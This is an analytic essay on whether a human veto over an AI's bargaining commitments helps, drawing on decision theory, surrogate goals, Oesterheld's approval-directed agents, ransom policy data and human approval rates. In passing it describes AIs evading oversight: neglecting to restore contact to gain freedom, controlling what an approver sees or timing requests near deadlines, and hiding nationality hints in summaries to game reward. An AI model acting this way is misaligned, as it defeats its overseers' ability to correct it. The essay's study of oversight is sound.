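DiGiovanni describes two tests the other side might apply. Participation independence requires the AI to make the same demands it would make if the other side refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would make if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. Suppose the company's AI demands 60% of the berths in a port whether or not a rival takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the rival would stay out. It passes the first test but fails the second. Researchers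 haven't settled which test matters.

If the second test matters, a surrogate goal may work only when the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already has the goal cares about the threats it will attract, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If the company sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target something it doesn't care about, it has much less reason to keep them moderate.

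Delay then does more harm than it seems to. Suppose the director spends a year considering the surrogate goal while letting the AI take firm positions in other negotiations. When she approves the goal, rivals may suspect that the AI set those positions with the goal in mind, and refuse to accept the goal. A policy of never paying ransoms is also a bargaining commitment, so the company might need to decide on the surrogate goal before adopting that policy.

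But DiGiovanni also warns that AIs may lose the chance to use SPIs by making hasty and crude commitments. A veto is good protection against those, but the director needs to recognise the few early commitments that keep options open. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, gives some candidates, such as handing future bargaining to a successor with a surrogate goal before settling any actual demands.

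In the same model, an AI may stop listening to a rival's announcements for a while to show that the rival cannot influence it by committing early. An approver could easily undermine this. If the director can overrule the AI and the rival can still call her, the rival has a strong incentive to commit early and then tell her so.

### When nobody can approve

DiGiovanni's agenda describes how the rule against an AI changing its values without human approval could backfire. In his scenario, developers adopt the rule to keep the AI's goals from drifting away from what people want, but they haven't thought much about surrogate goals. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity, and the AI can never adopt a surrogate goal because nobody is left to approve it. DiGiovanni proposes an exception that would let the AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it cannot check in with humans. He thinks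 this would add minimal risk of misalignment.

The exception may be riskier than that, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether both conditions held. An enemy could tamper with its values by cutting its communications and supplying a "surrogate goal" of the enemy's own design. An AI that wanted more freedom could neglect to repair the radio. Even an honest AI might choose a goal with bad side effects, and nobody could correct it. The developers could reduce these dangers by defining how long a silence must last and which goals qualify.

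The exception would also probably come too late if surrogate goals work only when adopted before other bargaining commitments, since the AI would have to wait until a war had killed its approvers. It would be safer for the approvers to test and approve a particular surrogate goal beforehand, while nobody is threatening them.

The AI might not need to change its values. DiGiovanni notes that it could instead adopt a policy of conceding to surrogate threats as often as to equally credible real ones. A rule that covered only changes to values would allow this, even if no humans were left. But it would also let an AI make other far-reaching commitments without asking, so a careful developer would probably want the rule to cover policies too.

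### Why consultation may fail

Approvers can fail to prevent a disaster even when they are alive and well. In a 2022 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that an AI that tries to do what its overseers want may still get into conflicts they would not endorse. It may lack the skills cooperation requires, or it may misunderstand its overseers' preferences about cooperation.

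Either failing could make the director's veto useless, because a veto only lets her reject what the AI proposes. An AI that doesn't know about surrogate goals will never propose one, so she can only choose between a worse commitment and none. An AI that wrongly believes she would rather fight than compromise may not ask her.

Consultation may also become too slow. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that AIs can always ask humans for advice, but that this might eventually take too long to be competitive. It suggests that AIs about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. If the director took a day to answer such an AI, the AI would wait the equivalent of a month.

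The number of proposals can also be a problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report on two ways that people can lose control of an AI even if it isn't hostile. They may trust it too much, or its decisions may become too complex or too numerous to oversee. People who can't keep up with an AI's decisions can easily start to trust it too much. A director who spends ten minutes on each proposal can consider 48 in an eight-hour day. If the AI submits 500, she must either delay most of them or approve them unread.

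She could review only the commitments that the company can't reverse. That would fit Redwood Research's plan, which would eventually hand AIs most of the work of managing risks but keep humans in control of long-run decisions about values. This approach wouldn't help with the tug captain, who needs an answer before the ship reaches the rocks. For such emergencies, she would have to approve a general policy in advance.

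### Whether the AI would choose better

Either the AI or the person could make the mistake, but the case against the veto assumes that the AI proposes good commitments and the person blocks them. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable. The planned tests also cover errors in reasoning, overconfidence about unsettled questions, and failure to gather information before a high-stakes commitment when there is time to do so.

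This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on initial tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, but gives no results. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines the next steps and roughly describes which mistakes are unambiguous. The agenda's evidence about current models is anecdotal. As of April 2026, DiGiovanni and his colleagues had found models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context, though helpful with some tasks. Models have improved quickly since then. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

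If the models really are poor at this, an approver who understands SPIs could catch serious mistakes. But few finance directors have heard of SPIs, and one who hasn't may approve the AI's crude commitment and reject its sophisticated one.

An experiment with language models gives some reason to think a veto need not block deals that benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a model played three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One proposed a plan, and any of the three could veto it. Across 120 offers, the voters approved all 37 that helped everyone. In each of the other 83, the representative whose group would have lost points voted no.

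The proposer caused most of the missed agreements. Half of the available plans would have benefited everyone, but the proposer offered one of them in only 6 of 60 games. It offered one in 31 of 60 when it could see how many groups gained under each plan. In an earlier study with a different model, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at one group's expense. Only two passed when unanimity was required, and both benefited everyone.

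The voters in these games were models, and each plan gave each group a definite number of points. A surrogate goal's value to the director is less definite, because it depends on thieves believing that the company would pay them not to burn their own money.

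## Whether the AI's or the approver's decision theory prevails

The arguments for and against a veto both depend on the assumption that the approver's reasoning shapes what the joint system does. If the AI's decision theory always prevailed, the director's causal judgment would neither stop reckless trades nor attract ransom demands. The closest formal test of this assumption is Oesterheld's study of approval-directed agents, which choose whatever act they expect an overseer to score most highly. He found that either the agent's or the overseer's decision theory can prevail, depending on what the overseer looks at before scoring.

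### Oesterheld's model

The agent chooses an act *a*, and the overseer then gives it a score *R*. She knows everything the agent knows. She may also have private information *e* about how to calculate the score, and she may make an observation *o* of what has happened in the world. The score is her estimate of *U*, which measures how good the world's history is by the standards of the system's designers. She can calculate it in two ways:

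- Evidential overseer: *R* = E[*U* | *e*, *a*, *o*]
- Causal overseer: *R* = E[*U* | *e*, do(*a*), *o*]

The agent wants the highest score, and it can also work out what to expect in two ways:

- Evidential agent: E[*R* | *a*]
- Causal agent: E[*R* | do(*a*)]

Causalists and evidentialists agree about what to believe once someone has acted. If an agent has just taken both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it has probably won only $1,000. Even for a causalist overseer, the evidential formula therefore gives the most accurate estimate of how well the agent has done. But the agent will choose its acts by whatever formula she uses to score it, so accurate scores could teach it to reason in a way she thinks is wrong. Oesterheld suggests she might prefer to score by the causal formula and get the choices she wants.

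### Scoring the outcome or the act

If the overseer sees how much money the agent wins in Newcomb's problem and scores it accordingly, her decision theory doesn't affect the score, because she has nothing to estimate. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, just as they would if they wanted the money for themselves.

Now suppose someone secretly invests the winnings for the designers' benefit, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent now takes one box, because doing so *causes* the higher score. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the box contains the million gives a score of $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

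Oesterheld worked through all eight combinations. The last two columns show which theory the agent's behaviour matches.

| What the overseer scores | Overseer's theory | With an EDT agent | With a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed outcome | EDT | EDT | CDT |
| The observed outcome | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| The act alone | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| The act alone | CDT | CDT | CDT |

Trades with distant civilisations fall in the bottom half of the table because nobody at the company will ever see whether the partner gave anything back. If the AI cared only about the director's scores, and she scored using causal decision theory, it would not propose such trades even if it used evidential decision theory itself, so she would have none to veto.

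The ransom rule could fall in either half, depending on what the director scores. If she scores the AI at the end of the year by how much the company lost to thieves, an evidential AI will want to sign the rule, because signing is evidence that no demand is coming. If she scores the signature on the day the AI signs, she will mark it down for giving up a cheap way to settle a demand, so the same AI will not sign.

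### The proof

When the overseer sees enough of the outcome, learning the act tells her nothing more about *U*. In symbols,

E[*U* | *e*, *a*, *o*] = E[*U* | *e*, *o*] and E[*U* | *e*, do(*a*), *o*] = E[*U* | *e*, *o*]

Her two formulas therefore give the same score. The rest follows from the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect new evidence to move an estimate in a particular direction. The overseer will know more than the agent when she gives the score, but the agent's best forecast of her estimate is its own estimate. An evidential agent's expected score is

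E[*R* | *a*] = E[ E[*U* | *e*, *a*, *o*] | *a* ] = E[*U* | *a*]

and the same steps with do(*a*) in place of *a* give E[*U* | do(*a*)] for a causal agent. Each agent maximises *U* by its own theory.

When the overseer sees only the act, *o* drops out of her formulas. If she and the agent are both evidential, the law of total expectation again gives E[*U* | *a*]. If she is causal and the agent is evidential, the agent's expected score is

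E[*R* | *a*] = Σₑ P(*e* | *a*) × E[*U* | *e*, do(*a*)]

In the model, her private information is independent of the act, so P(*e* | *a*) equals P(*e* | do(*a*)) and the sum equals E[*U* | do(*a*)]. The evidential agent therefore maximises causal expected utility.

A causal agent behaves the same way here, because the score depends only on the act and on *e*, and nothing in the past influences both the choice and the score. Hence E[*R* | do(*a*)] = E[*R* | *a*], and the agent's own decision theory makes no difference. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on *a* differs from conditioning on do(*a*) because something in the past influenced both the agent's choice and the contents of the box.

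### Keeping outcomes out of the score

Oesterheld concludes that designers who want the overseer to settle questions of decision theory must have her score each act before she learns anything new about the world. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the act and its results, the designers need to make sure she and the agent follow the same theory.

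Outcomes can still affect the score indirectly. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained AI models on a similar principle, though for a reason unrelated to Newcomb's problem. They wanted to stop models from learning multi-step tricks that earn high scores in ways the designers would reject. Their method rewards each step according to how useful the overseer expects it to be, and gives no credit for what happens later.

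In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, but the new method did not. The hints came back when the experimenters scored each summary by having a fixed version of the model finish the case and checking its decision.

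The safest and most restrictive scoring rule that Farquhar and colleagues describe scores an act by whether it would help the overseer if she had to finish the task herself. An AI trained this way wouldn't learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend the method for systems of that time. An overseer who used this rule would get an AI that proposes surrogate goals only if she could see the point of them.

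### Limits of the result

The proof covers single decisions. One of those decisions can be the choice of a whole policy, but Oesterheld sets aside whether an agent should choose the best policy in advance or the best act at each point. Updateless agents differ from the others on this question, so his table doesn't show what happens when an updateless AI has a causal overseer.

His causal diagrams also leave out the link between an agent and its copy. Two copies of a program give the same answer even though neither influences the other, and this link remains even for someone who knows their shared source code. He expects his result to hold when the link is included but doesn't prove it for every way of representing the link. The missing proof matters for the ransom case because the AI's whole argument there rests on its similarity to the stolen copy.

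The model assumes an agent that already understands its situation and follows CDT or EDT. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) considered agents that have to learn which acts bring the most reward. They proved that such a learner can settle on a policy only if the policy is ratifiable, meaning that its acts are the best available given that the agent follows it. Taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent known to take one box would find the million and could get $1,000 more by taking both. So if the company rewarded this kind of learner by results, it might get something like a causal AI without having chosen one. In some environments, the learner never settles on any policy.

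Another assumption is that the agent cares only about its score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true of language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other learned the reverse. The more the copies' coding styles diverged toward what each had learned graders reward, the more the model was acting on what it thought would earn reward. This difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Real systems may therefore become more like Oesterheld's agent as this kind of training continues, but they follow their beliefs about the grader, so an AI that mistook a causal director for an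 evidentialist would take one box to please her.

An agent's decision theory may still matter even if the agent cares only about its current score. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 from the agent in the next round. If every agent presses it, each ends up with −9. An agent that expects its predecessor to reason as it does may not press the button, because pressing it would be evidence that the predecessor pressed it too. The post discusses giving AIs a deliberately "dumb" decision theory that ignores such links and can't precommit, but an AI with that decision theory would pay ransoms.

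### Strict and lenient vetoes

Oesterheld's overseer scores the AI's actions but can't block them, and neither he nor anyone else discussed here has proved that his result extends to a veto. The director has to decide before the AI acts, and so before she can see the money. That resembles scoring the act alone, which suggests that her decision theory should prevail. But she gives the AI only a yes or no, and the outcome depends on how good an act must be for her to approve it.

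A strict approver blocks any proposal that she thinks is worse than some available alternative, while a lenient one blocks only proposals she thinks are worse than doing nothing. Suppose the AI is evidential and proposes to take one box. A strict causal director blocks this because she thinks taking both boxes would be worth $1,000 more. Her veto can't stop the AI from taking neither box, but the AI does better by taking both. If the predictor is right about the joint system 90% of the time, the company can then expect $101,000. A lenient director compares one box with no boxes and doesn't object, so the company can expect $900,000.

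In the same way, a strict evidential director would force a causal AI to one-box, while a lenient one would let it take both boxes. So in Newcomb's problem, the approver's theory prevails under a strict veto and the AI's prevails under a lenient one. A strict veto is close to a power to give orders, because the AI can only take the one action the director will approve or do nothing.

A causal director would treat some of the earlier examples as follows:

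| AI's proposal | Compared with the best alternative | Compared with doing nothing | Strict veto | Lenient veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 worse | Better, if the million may be there | Blocks | Allows |
| Cooperate with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma | $1,000 worse | Better, if the copy may cooperate | Blocks | Allows |
| Pay the writer of the termite letter | $1,000 worse | $1,000 worse | Blocks | Blocks |
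| Spend $1 million on a distant civilisation | $1 million worse | $1 million worse | Blocks | Blocks |
| Pay the tug captain once the ship is safe | $1 million worse | $1 million worse | Blocks | Blocks |

A lenient veto lets the AI pass up a gain for acausal reasons but stops it from handing over money for them. It therefore keeps most of a strict veto's protection against strange trades, with less of a downside. It also lets an updateless AI follow its decision theory in some cases. If both boxes are transparent and the million is visible, a strict director blocks the AI from leaving the $1,000 behind, whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory. A lenient director allows it, because leaving with $1 million is better than leaving with nothing. But both rules block the captain's payment, so neither saves the ship.

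Both rules can fail if the AI controls what the director sees. A strict director can compare a proposal only with the alternatives she knows about, and those may come from the AI. A lenient director needs to know only what will happen if the company does nothing, but an AI could make that look worse by waiting to ask until just before a deadline.

### A policy of refusing ransoms

The contrast is less clear when the AI proposes to bind itself never to pay a ransom. If the thieves haven't yet chosen a target, a director who uses causal decision theory may approve the policy under either rule. Once the thieves have finished testing the stolen copy, she sees only the policy's downside, a loss of 100 instead of 10 if a demand comes, so a strict director blocks it.

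What a lenient director does depends on what counts as doing nothing:

- If it means leaving the AI free to decide later, and the AI would then pay, the policy is worse by 90 and she blocks it.
- If it means that no money leaves the company's account, refusing *is* doing nothing, so she allows the policy.

On the first reading, a lenient veto blocks the promise exactly when the AI would give in without it. If the AI would refuse anyway, the director has no objection, but the promise then does little except reassure outsiders. A company that wants a lenient veto to allow deterrence would have to write the second reading into its rules. The company could still end up paying ransoms, because if the AI proposed to pay 10 to avoid losing 100, a lenient director would allow that too, and the AI's theory would again prevail.

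### Christiano's case for leaving it to the overseer

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes an agent called Arthur, who estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible act after considering it at length, and then takes the act with the highest expected rating. Christiano expected Arthur to act according to Hugh's views on decision theory. Oesterheld later proved this for overseers who score only the act.

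Christiano thought this was an advantage because it avoids lock-in. An AI with a fixed goal might never correct a bad choice of decision theory, a bad prior or a bad attitude to infinity. Arthur isn't committed to any of these, and he can even change how he makes decisions if Hugh would approve. "We don't need to make a decision until the situation actually arises," Christiano writes. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* adds that if the best current theory has consequences people recognise as repugnant, the overseer will reject them, so Hugh would presumably not approve of Arthur burning to death to keep a resolution about boxes.

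For a target of extortion, though, waiting until the situation arises can be a mistake, because a policy of refusal has to be in place before the thieves choose their target. The director could approve the policy early, but then she would be locking in part of a decision theory after all. Christiano mentions extortion as a possible problem for the agent's internal workings, where someone might threaten one component of the AI into forgetting a critical fact. He writes that he doesn't take such worries too seriously, either there or for the agent as a whole. That seems too dismissive if the overseer would pay.

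Part of his answer might be that Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after thinking for a few hours, perhaps with assistants and powerful computers. That answer may be firmer than what a frightened director says in the moment. Under an ordinary veto, the company gets the director's actual answer, even if she gives it in a panic.

A veto also lacks the detail of Hugh's ratings. Christiano imagines that Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best act and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because he has a 99% chance of getting the 1. Christiano proposes that Hugh mark down behaviour that was risky given what Arthur knew, and rate disasters much lower than excessive caution. A director who can only approve or block cannot give a very bad rating. An AI that aimed only to get its proposals approved would treat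 a veto of a ruinous commitment and a veto of a trivial one as equally bad.

Arthur acts only on what looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of his decisions is limited by the weaker of the two. The same is true of the director and the AI, in decision theory as much as in shipping. If her decision theory prevails, the company gets her mistakes about acausal reasoning even when the AI knows better.

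### What an outsider has to predict

An outsider who can forecast the result can ignore all of this. Newcomb's predictor needs to know only how many boxes the joint system will take. Oesterheld's eight combinations produce only two patterns of behaviour, and the predictor treats an evidential AI under a strict causal director the same as a causal AI acting alone. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes Newcomb-like problems as ones in which rewards may depend directly on the agent's policy. Under that description, the policy need not come from a single mind.

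A predictor who studied only the AI could get the joint system wrong. She might see that the AI favours one box and put in the million, only for a strict director to make it take both. The company would collect $1,001,000, but this would probably stop working once predictors had heard of the director. The thieves in the ransom case also studied only the AI. If the copy refused every mock demand and they gave up, the director's willingness to pay made no difference to the outcome.

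Thieves who can forecast the AI perfectly may still wrongly expect the director to overrule it and pay, so doubt about her can do harm even if she never intervenes. If more than one in ten thieves made that mistake and carried out the threat, always refusing would cost the company more than always paying. To benefit from refusing, the company has to make the director as predictable as the AI.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* points out that a person can't inspect every plan an advanced AI considers, since even a human considers several a second on an ordinary day. The AI would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, which might depart from her real views and would be no better than she is at judging plans she doesn't understand. If that stand-in were part of the AI's weights, anyone who stole the weights would also get a copy of the approver. The thieves could then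 test the AI and the stand-in together as thoroughly as they tested the AI. This would protect the company if the stand-in always refused, but expose it if the stand-in could be frightened into paying.

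## How people and AI models respond to threats and predictors

Real approvers may differ from the director in the ransom example, who thinks causally and is tempted to pay when threatened. A person might take one box in Newcomb's problem and still pay a ransom, or take both boxes and refuse to pay out of anger. The example also assumes that AI models reject causal decision theory and don't give in to threats from other agents.

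### Newcomb's problem among philosophers and the public

Decision theorists fit the causal label best. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports how 1,071 philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. About 39% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, which is the causal choice, 31% towards taking one, and the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough to answer. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists surveyed favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

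Other groups mostly lean the other way. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes three older studies and adds two with American participants recruited online. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports the result of a 2012 survey on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk discuss decision theory.

| Respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes |
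|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | 89% | 11% |
| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 65% | 35% |
| LessWrong users, 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% |
| Americans online, first new study | 99 | 85% | 15% |
| Americans online, second new study | 92 | 34% | 66% |

The remaining LessWrong users were unsure, didn't understand the question or left it blank. A poll of *Guardian* readers in 2016 was closer, with 53.5% of about 31,850 voters choosing one box. Readers who answer such polls are not a random sample, and the *Scientific American* readers had just read an argument for each side. Still, the overall pattern agrees with *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, which covers polls collected by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein. In those polls, philosophers tend to favour two boxes, while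 other groups divide more evenly and tend to favour one.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative because the two studies used nearly the same scenario. A game-show host offers the participant $1,000. A machine that has made 2 million predictions without an error has already paid $1 million into her account if it predicted that she would refuse the offer. In the first study, 84 of 99 people refused the $1,000, while in the second, 61 of 92 took it.

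The researchers had added a sentence saying that the machine collected its information before the show, recruited people through a different website, and asked two extra comprehension questions about what a participant would win if the machine were wrong. They suspect that the questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also explained where the prediction came from and still found that most participants took one box. Thinking about a mistaken prediction makes it obvious that the money is either in the account or not. But because all three changes were made at once, the studies can't show how much each contributed.

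Even people who take both boxes don't seem to reason as causal decision theorists do. A causal decision theorist takes the $1,000, but if she later forgot her choice, she would be delighted to learn that she had refused it, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. When the researchers asked participants which they would rather learn, 56 of the 61 two-boxers in the second study preferred to learn that they had taken the $1,000. One-boxers may not be evidential decision theorists either. The researchers think that many people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as causal, without believing that their choice changes the past.

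So "causal-leaning" describes decision theorists fairly well, but not the public. Most people probably have no settled view, and how an AI describes the choice can influence which view they take. In the ransom example, the AI could tell the director only what happens when the thieves predict the company correctly. Or it could also ask her to consider what happens when they are wrong. If she responds as the online participants did, she will be more likely to sign the rule against paying after the first description and less likely after the second.

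This weakens both sides of the argument about the veto. A director without firm causal views might approve a rule that deters thieves who have already finished their tests, but she would also protect less reliably against strange trades. Her protection may be stronger against distant civilisations than against familiar predictors. The game-show machine had made 2 million correct predictions, but nobody has seen a distant civilisation reciprocate, so she has no striking correlation to mistake for a cause.

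All these polls were about a hypothetical prize. No respondent faced a threat, made a decision for a company or bound one for years. The polls are good evidence that people's first reactions to predictors vary and are easy to shift, but weak evidence about what a finance director would sign after taking legal advice.

### Refusing unfair offers

Newcomb's problem contains no threat, so we can't tell from a person's answer whether she would resist one. The ultimatum game, which economists have studied, is closer to a threat. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept any positive offer, but in many laboratory experiments responders reject offers below about 20% of the sum roughly half the time.

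People can refuse an offer even when accepting it would leave them better off. They do this without following any unusual decision theory, apparently because they resent unfair treatment. Schwarz thought this kind of pride could make a causal reasoner stand firm.

Refusing a ransom is much more expensive, however. Someone who rejects $20 out of $100 costs the proposer $80, or four dollars for each dollar she gives up. In the extortion game used earlier, refusing costs the company 90 more than paying, while the thieves lose 5 instead of gaining 10, a difference of 15. The director therefore gives up six units for each unit she takes from them. Someone who likes to punish unfairness could easily reject a low offer in a laboratory and still pay the thieves.

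Higher stakes weaken that taste. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues ran the game in northeast India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Their design led proposers to make many low offers, which are rare in most such experiments. Responders were less likely to reject the same percentage when the sum was larger, and rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. The result doesn't carry over exactly, because those responders were turning down a gain and the director would be accepting a loss. But it suggests that experiments with small sums exaggerate how firm people would be when a company's survival is at stake.

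Repeated play gives people another reason to resist. In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with computer programs over many rounds. Some programs were generous, while others were extortionate, rewarding cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile but always keeping a larger share of the gains. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against but less than the generous programs. People did not fully cooperate with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own earnings and the programs' earnings even more.

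In Hilbe's experiment, "extortion" means taking an unfair share of a continuing relationship, with no threat to destroy anything. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people who deal with the same exploiter repeatedly will make exploitation less profitable. It is less reassuring for a company that will hear from a particular gang only once. Players in the experiment and responders in the ultimatum game also decided during the game, and none had to choose a policy beforehand and let others predict it.

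### Kidnap ransoms and no-concession policies

Governments choose policies in advance, and some have long said that they will not pay kidnappers. Whether refusing makes later kidnappings less likely is a separate question from how much it harms the hostages kidnappers already hold.

On deterrence, the best-known estimates support refusing concessions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%.

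*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), a report for the think tank New America, disputes that refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens from kidnapping. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman examined kidnappings of Westerners and found no sign that terrorists disproportionately kidnapped citizens of countries that paid. Refusal also appeared to put people already held hostage at much greater risk. Of the hostages held by jihadist groups, 81% of those from the European Union went free, compared with 25% of Americans. Ransoms are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because some groups had political reasons to kill Americans.

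Both findings could be correct. Ransoms may finance kidnappers and encourage them to take more foreigners, even if they seldom know a victim's nationality before they seize her. In that case, a country that refuses to pay protects everyone slightly, and its own citizens no more than others. This matters for the company because its refusal is supposed to deter thieves who predict it. Thieves who test a stolen copy of the AI know which company they are dealing with and can avoid one that refuses, but those who attack thousands of companies at random can't, so the company's refusal mainly benefits others.

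The kidnapping record concerns causal deterrence, in which later kidnappers learn what a government did and respond to it. No government has to decide whether to keep refusing a kidnapper who has already finished predicting it, which is the decision on which the causal director and her AI disagree.

### Laws that take away the power to pay

Families usually have stronger reasons to pay than governments do. After decades of kidnappings, Italy passed a law in 1991 under which magistrates freeze the assets of the victim and close relatives. This resembles the lock on the company's bank account that the director can't open, because it doesn't rely on a frightened family having the courage to refuse payment.

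Kidnappings for ransom became rare in Italy, but the law can't explain the whole decline. They peaked at about 75 in 1977 and had already fallen a long way by 1991. Better policing is another possible explanation. The law also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and raise the money elsewhere. And it had an exception, since the authorities could permit a payment as part of a police operation.

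Ransomware, in which criminals encrypt or steal a victim's data and demand money, is closest to the company's situation. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network counted $1.1 billion in ransomware payments reported for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. Reported incidents fell only slightly, from 1,512 to 1,476. These figures come from reports filed by financial institutions, so they miss many victims who refused to pay and can't show whether attacks became less common.

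Coveware, a firm that helps victims deal with ransomware gangs, reported that 23% of its cases ended in payment in the third quarter of 2025, compared with 85% at the beginning of 2019. Organisations can evidently learn to refuse. Some probably refuse because they have good backups, and others because they doubt that criminals will delete stolen data, so the decline doesn't show that people have become braver.

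A payment rate of 23% is below the one-third threshold derived earlier, yet the gangs still operate. One likely reason is that they lose very little when a demand fails. If they lost 1 instead of 5 on a failed demand and still gained 10 from a payment, demands would be profitable whenever more than one victim in 11 paid. The director would then have to be much firmer than the original figures suggested.

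In July 2025 the UK government said it would ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransomware demands, which would take the decision whether to pay away from those victims. Other victims would have to tell the authorities before paying. Both measures still needed legislation at the time.

People approve a ban on ransom payments while nobody is threatening them, and officials' support for it suggests that they see the value of binding themselves in advance. The ban also prevents a hospital whose systems are down from paying to restore them. But officials who defend the ban expect it to affect criminals' future choices, so their support doesn't show that they would accept the AI's argument about thieves who have already made up their minds.

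### How carefully people approve requests

The director's reasoning can have an effect only if she applies it to the request in front of her. Figures from programming agents suggest that people often stop reviewing each step. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

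A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests to edit a file or run a test are harmless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. That is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone, but it would be a bad way to supervise binding commitments, because the company would already be bound by the time the director noticed the problem.

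In the two online studies of Newcomb's problem, researchers recruited 343 and 320 people, then excluded 71% of each group for failing attention checks, ignoring instructions or answering a comprehension question wrongly. Some were excluded for misunderstanding a separate story about a pill, so the figure overstates how many misunderstood the predictor. Participants also earned only $1 or $1.50, and a finance director would have far more reason to concentrate. Even so, a proposal to bind the company against thieves who have already tested a copy of its AI is harder to follow than a game show, so an approver could misunderstand it before considering the decision theory.

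A company could use the researchers' method and ask the director a few comprehension questions before accepting her signature. It might ask her what happens if the thieves are right about the company and what happens if they are wrong. The second study suggests that the questions may influence her answer, so someone other than the AI should write them.

### Models' answers to Newcomb-like problems

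Language models have become very good at working out what each decision theory recommends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the capability questions in DTBench, the decision theory test described earlier. Random guessing would get 40% right, according to Epoch AI.

The same models are further from the maximum score when they judge the quality of arguments. Cooper and colleagues also built a test that compares a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk with the ratings of human experts. This test makes up 60% of their overall index. Claude Opus 5, the best model in August 2026, scored 73.6 on the index, and they estimate that the practical maximum is about 91. An AI may therefore know exactly what evidential decision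 theory implies about a stolen copy and still misjudge an argument for following it. The director would need help mainly with misjudgments of this kind.

Models favour causal decision theory less than decision theorists do. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. More capable models also tend to favour evidential answers over causal ones on DTBench, with a correlation of about 0.8 across models. Nobody knows why models hold these views. Better reasoning may lead models to them, but models may also pick them up from LessWrong and similar sites in their training data.

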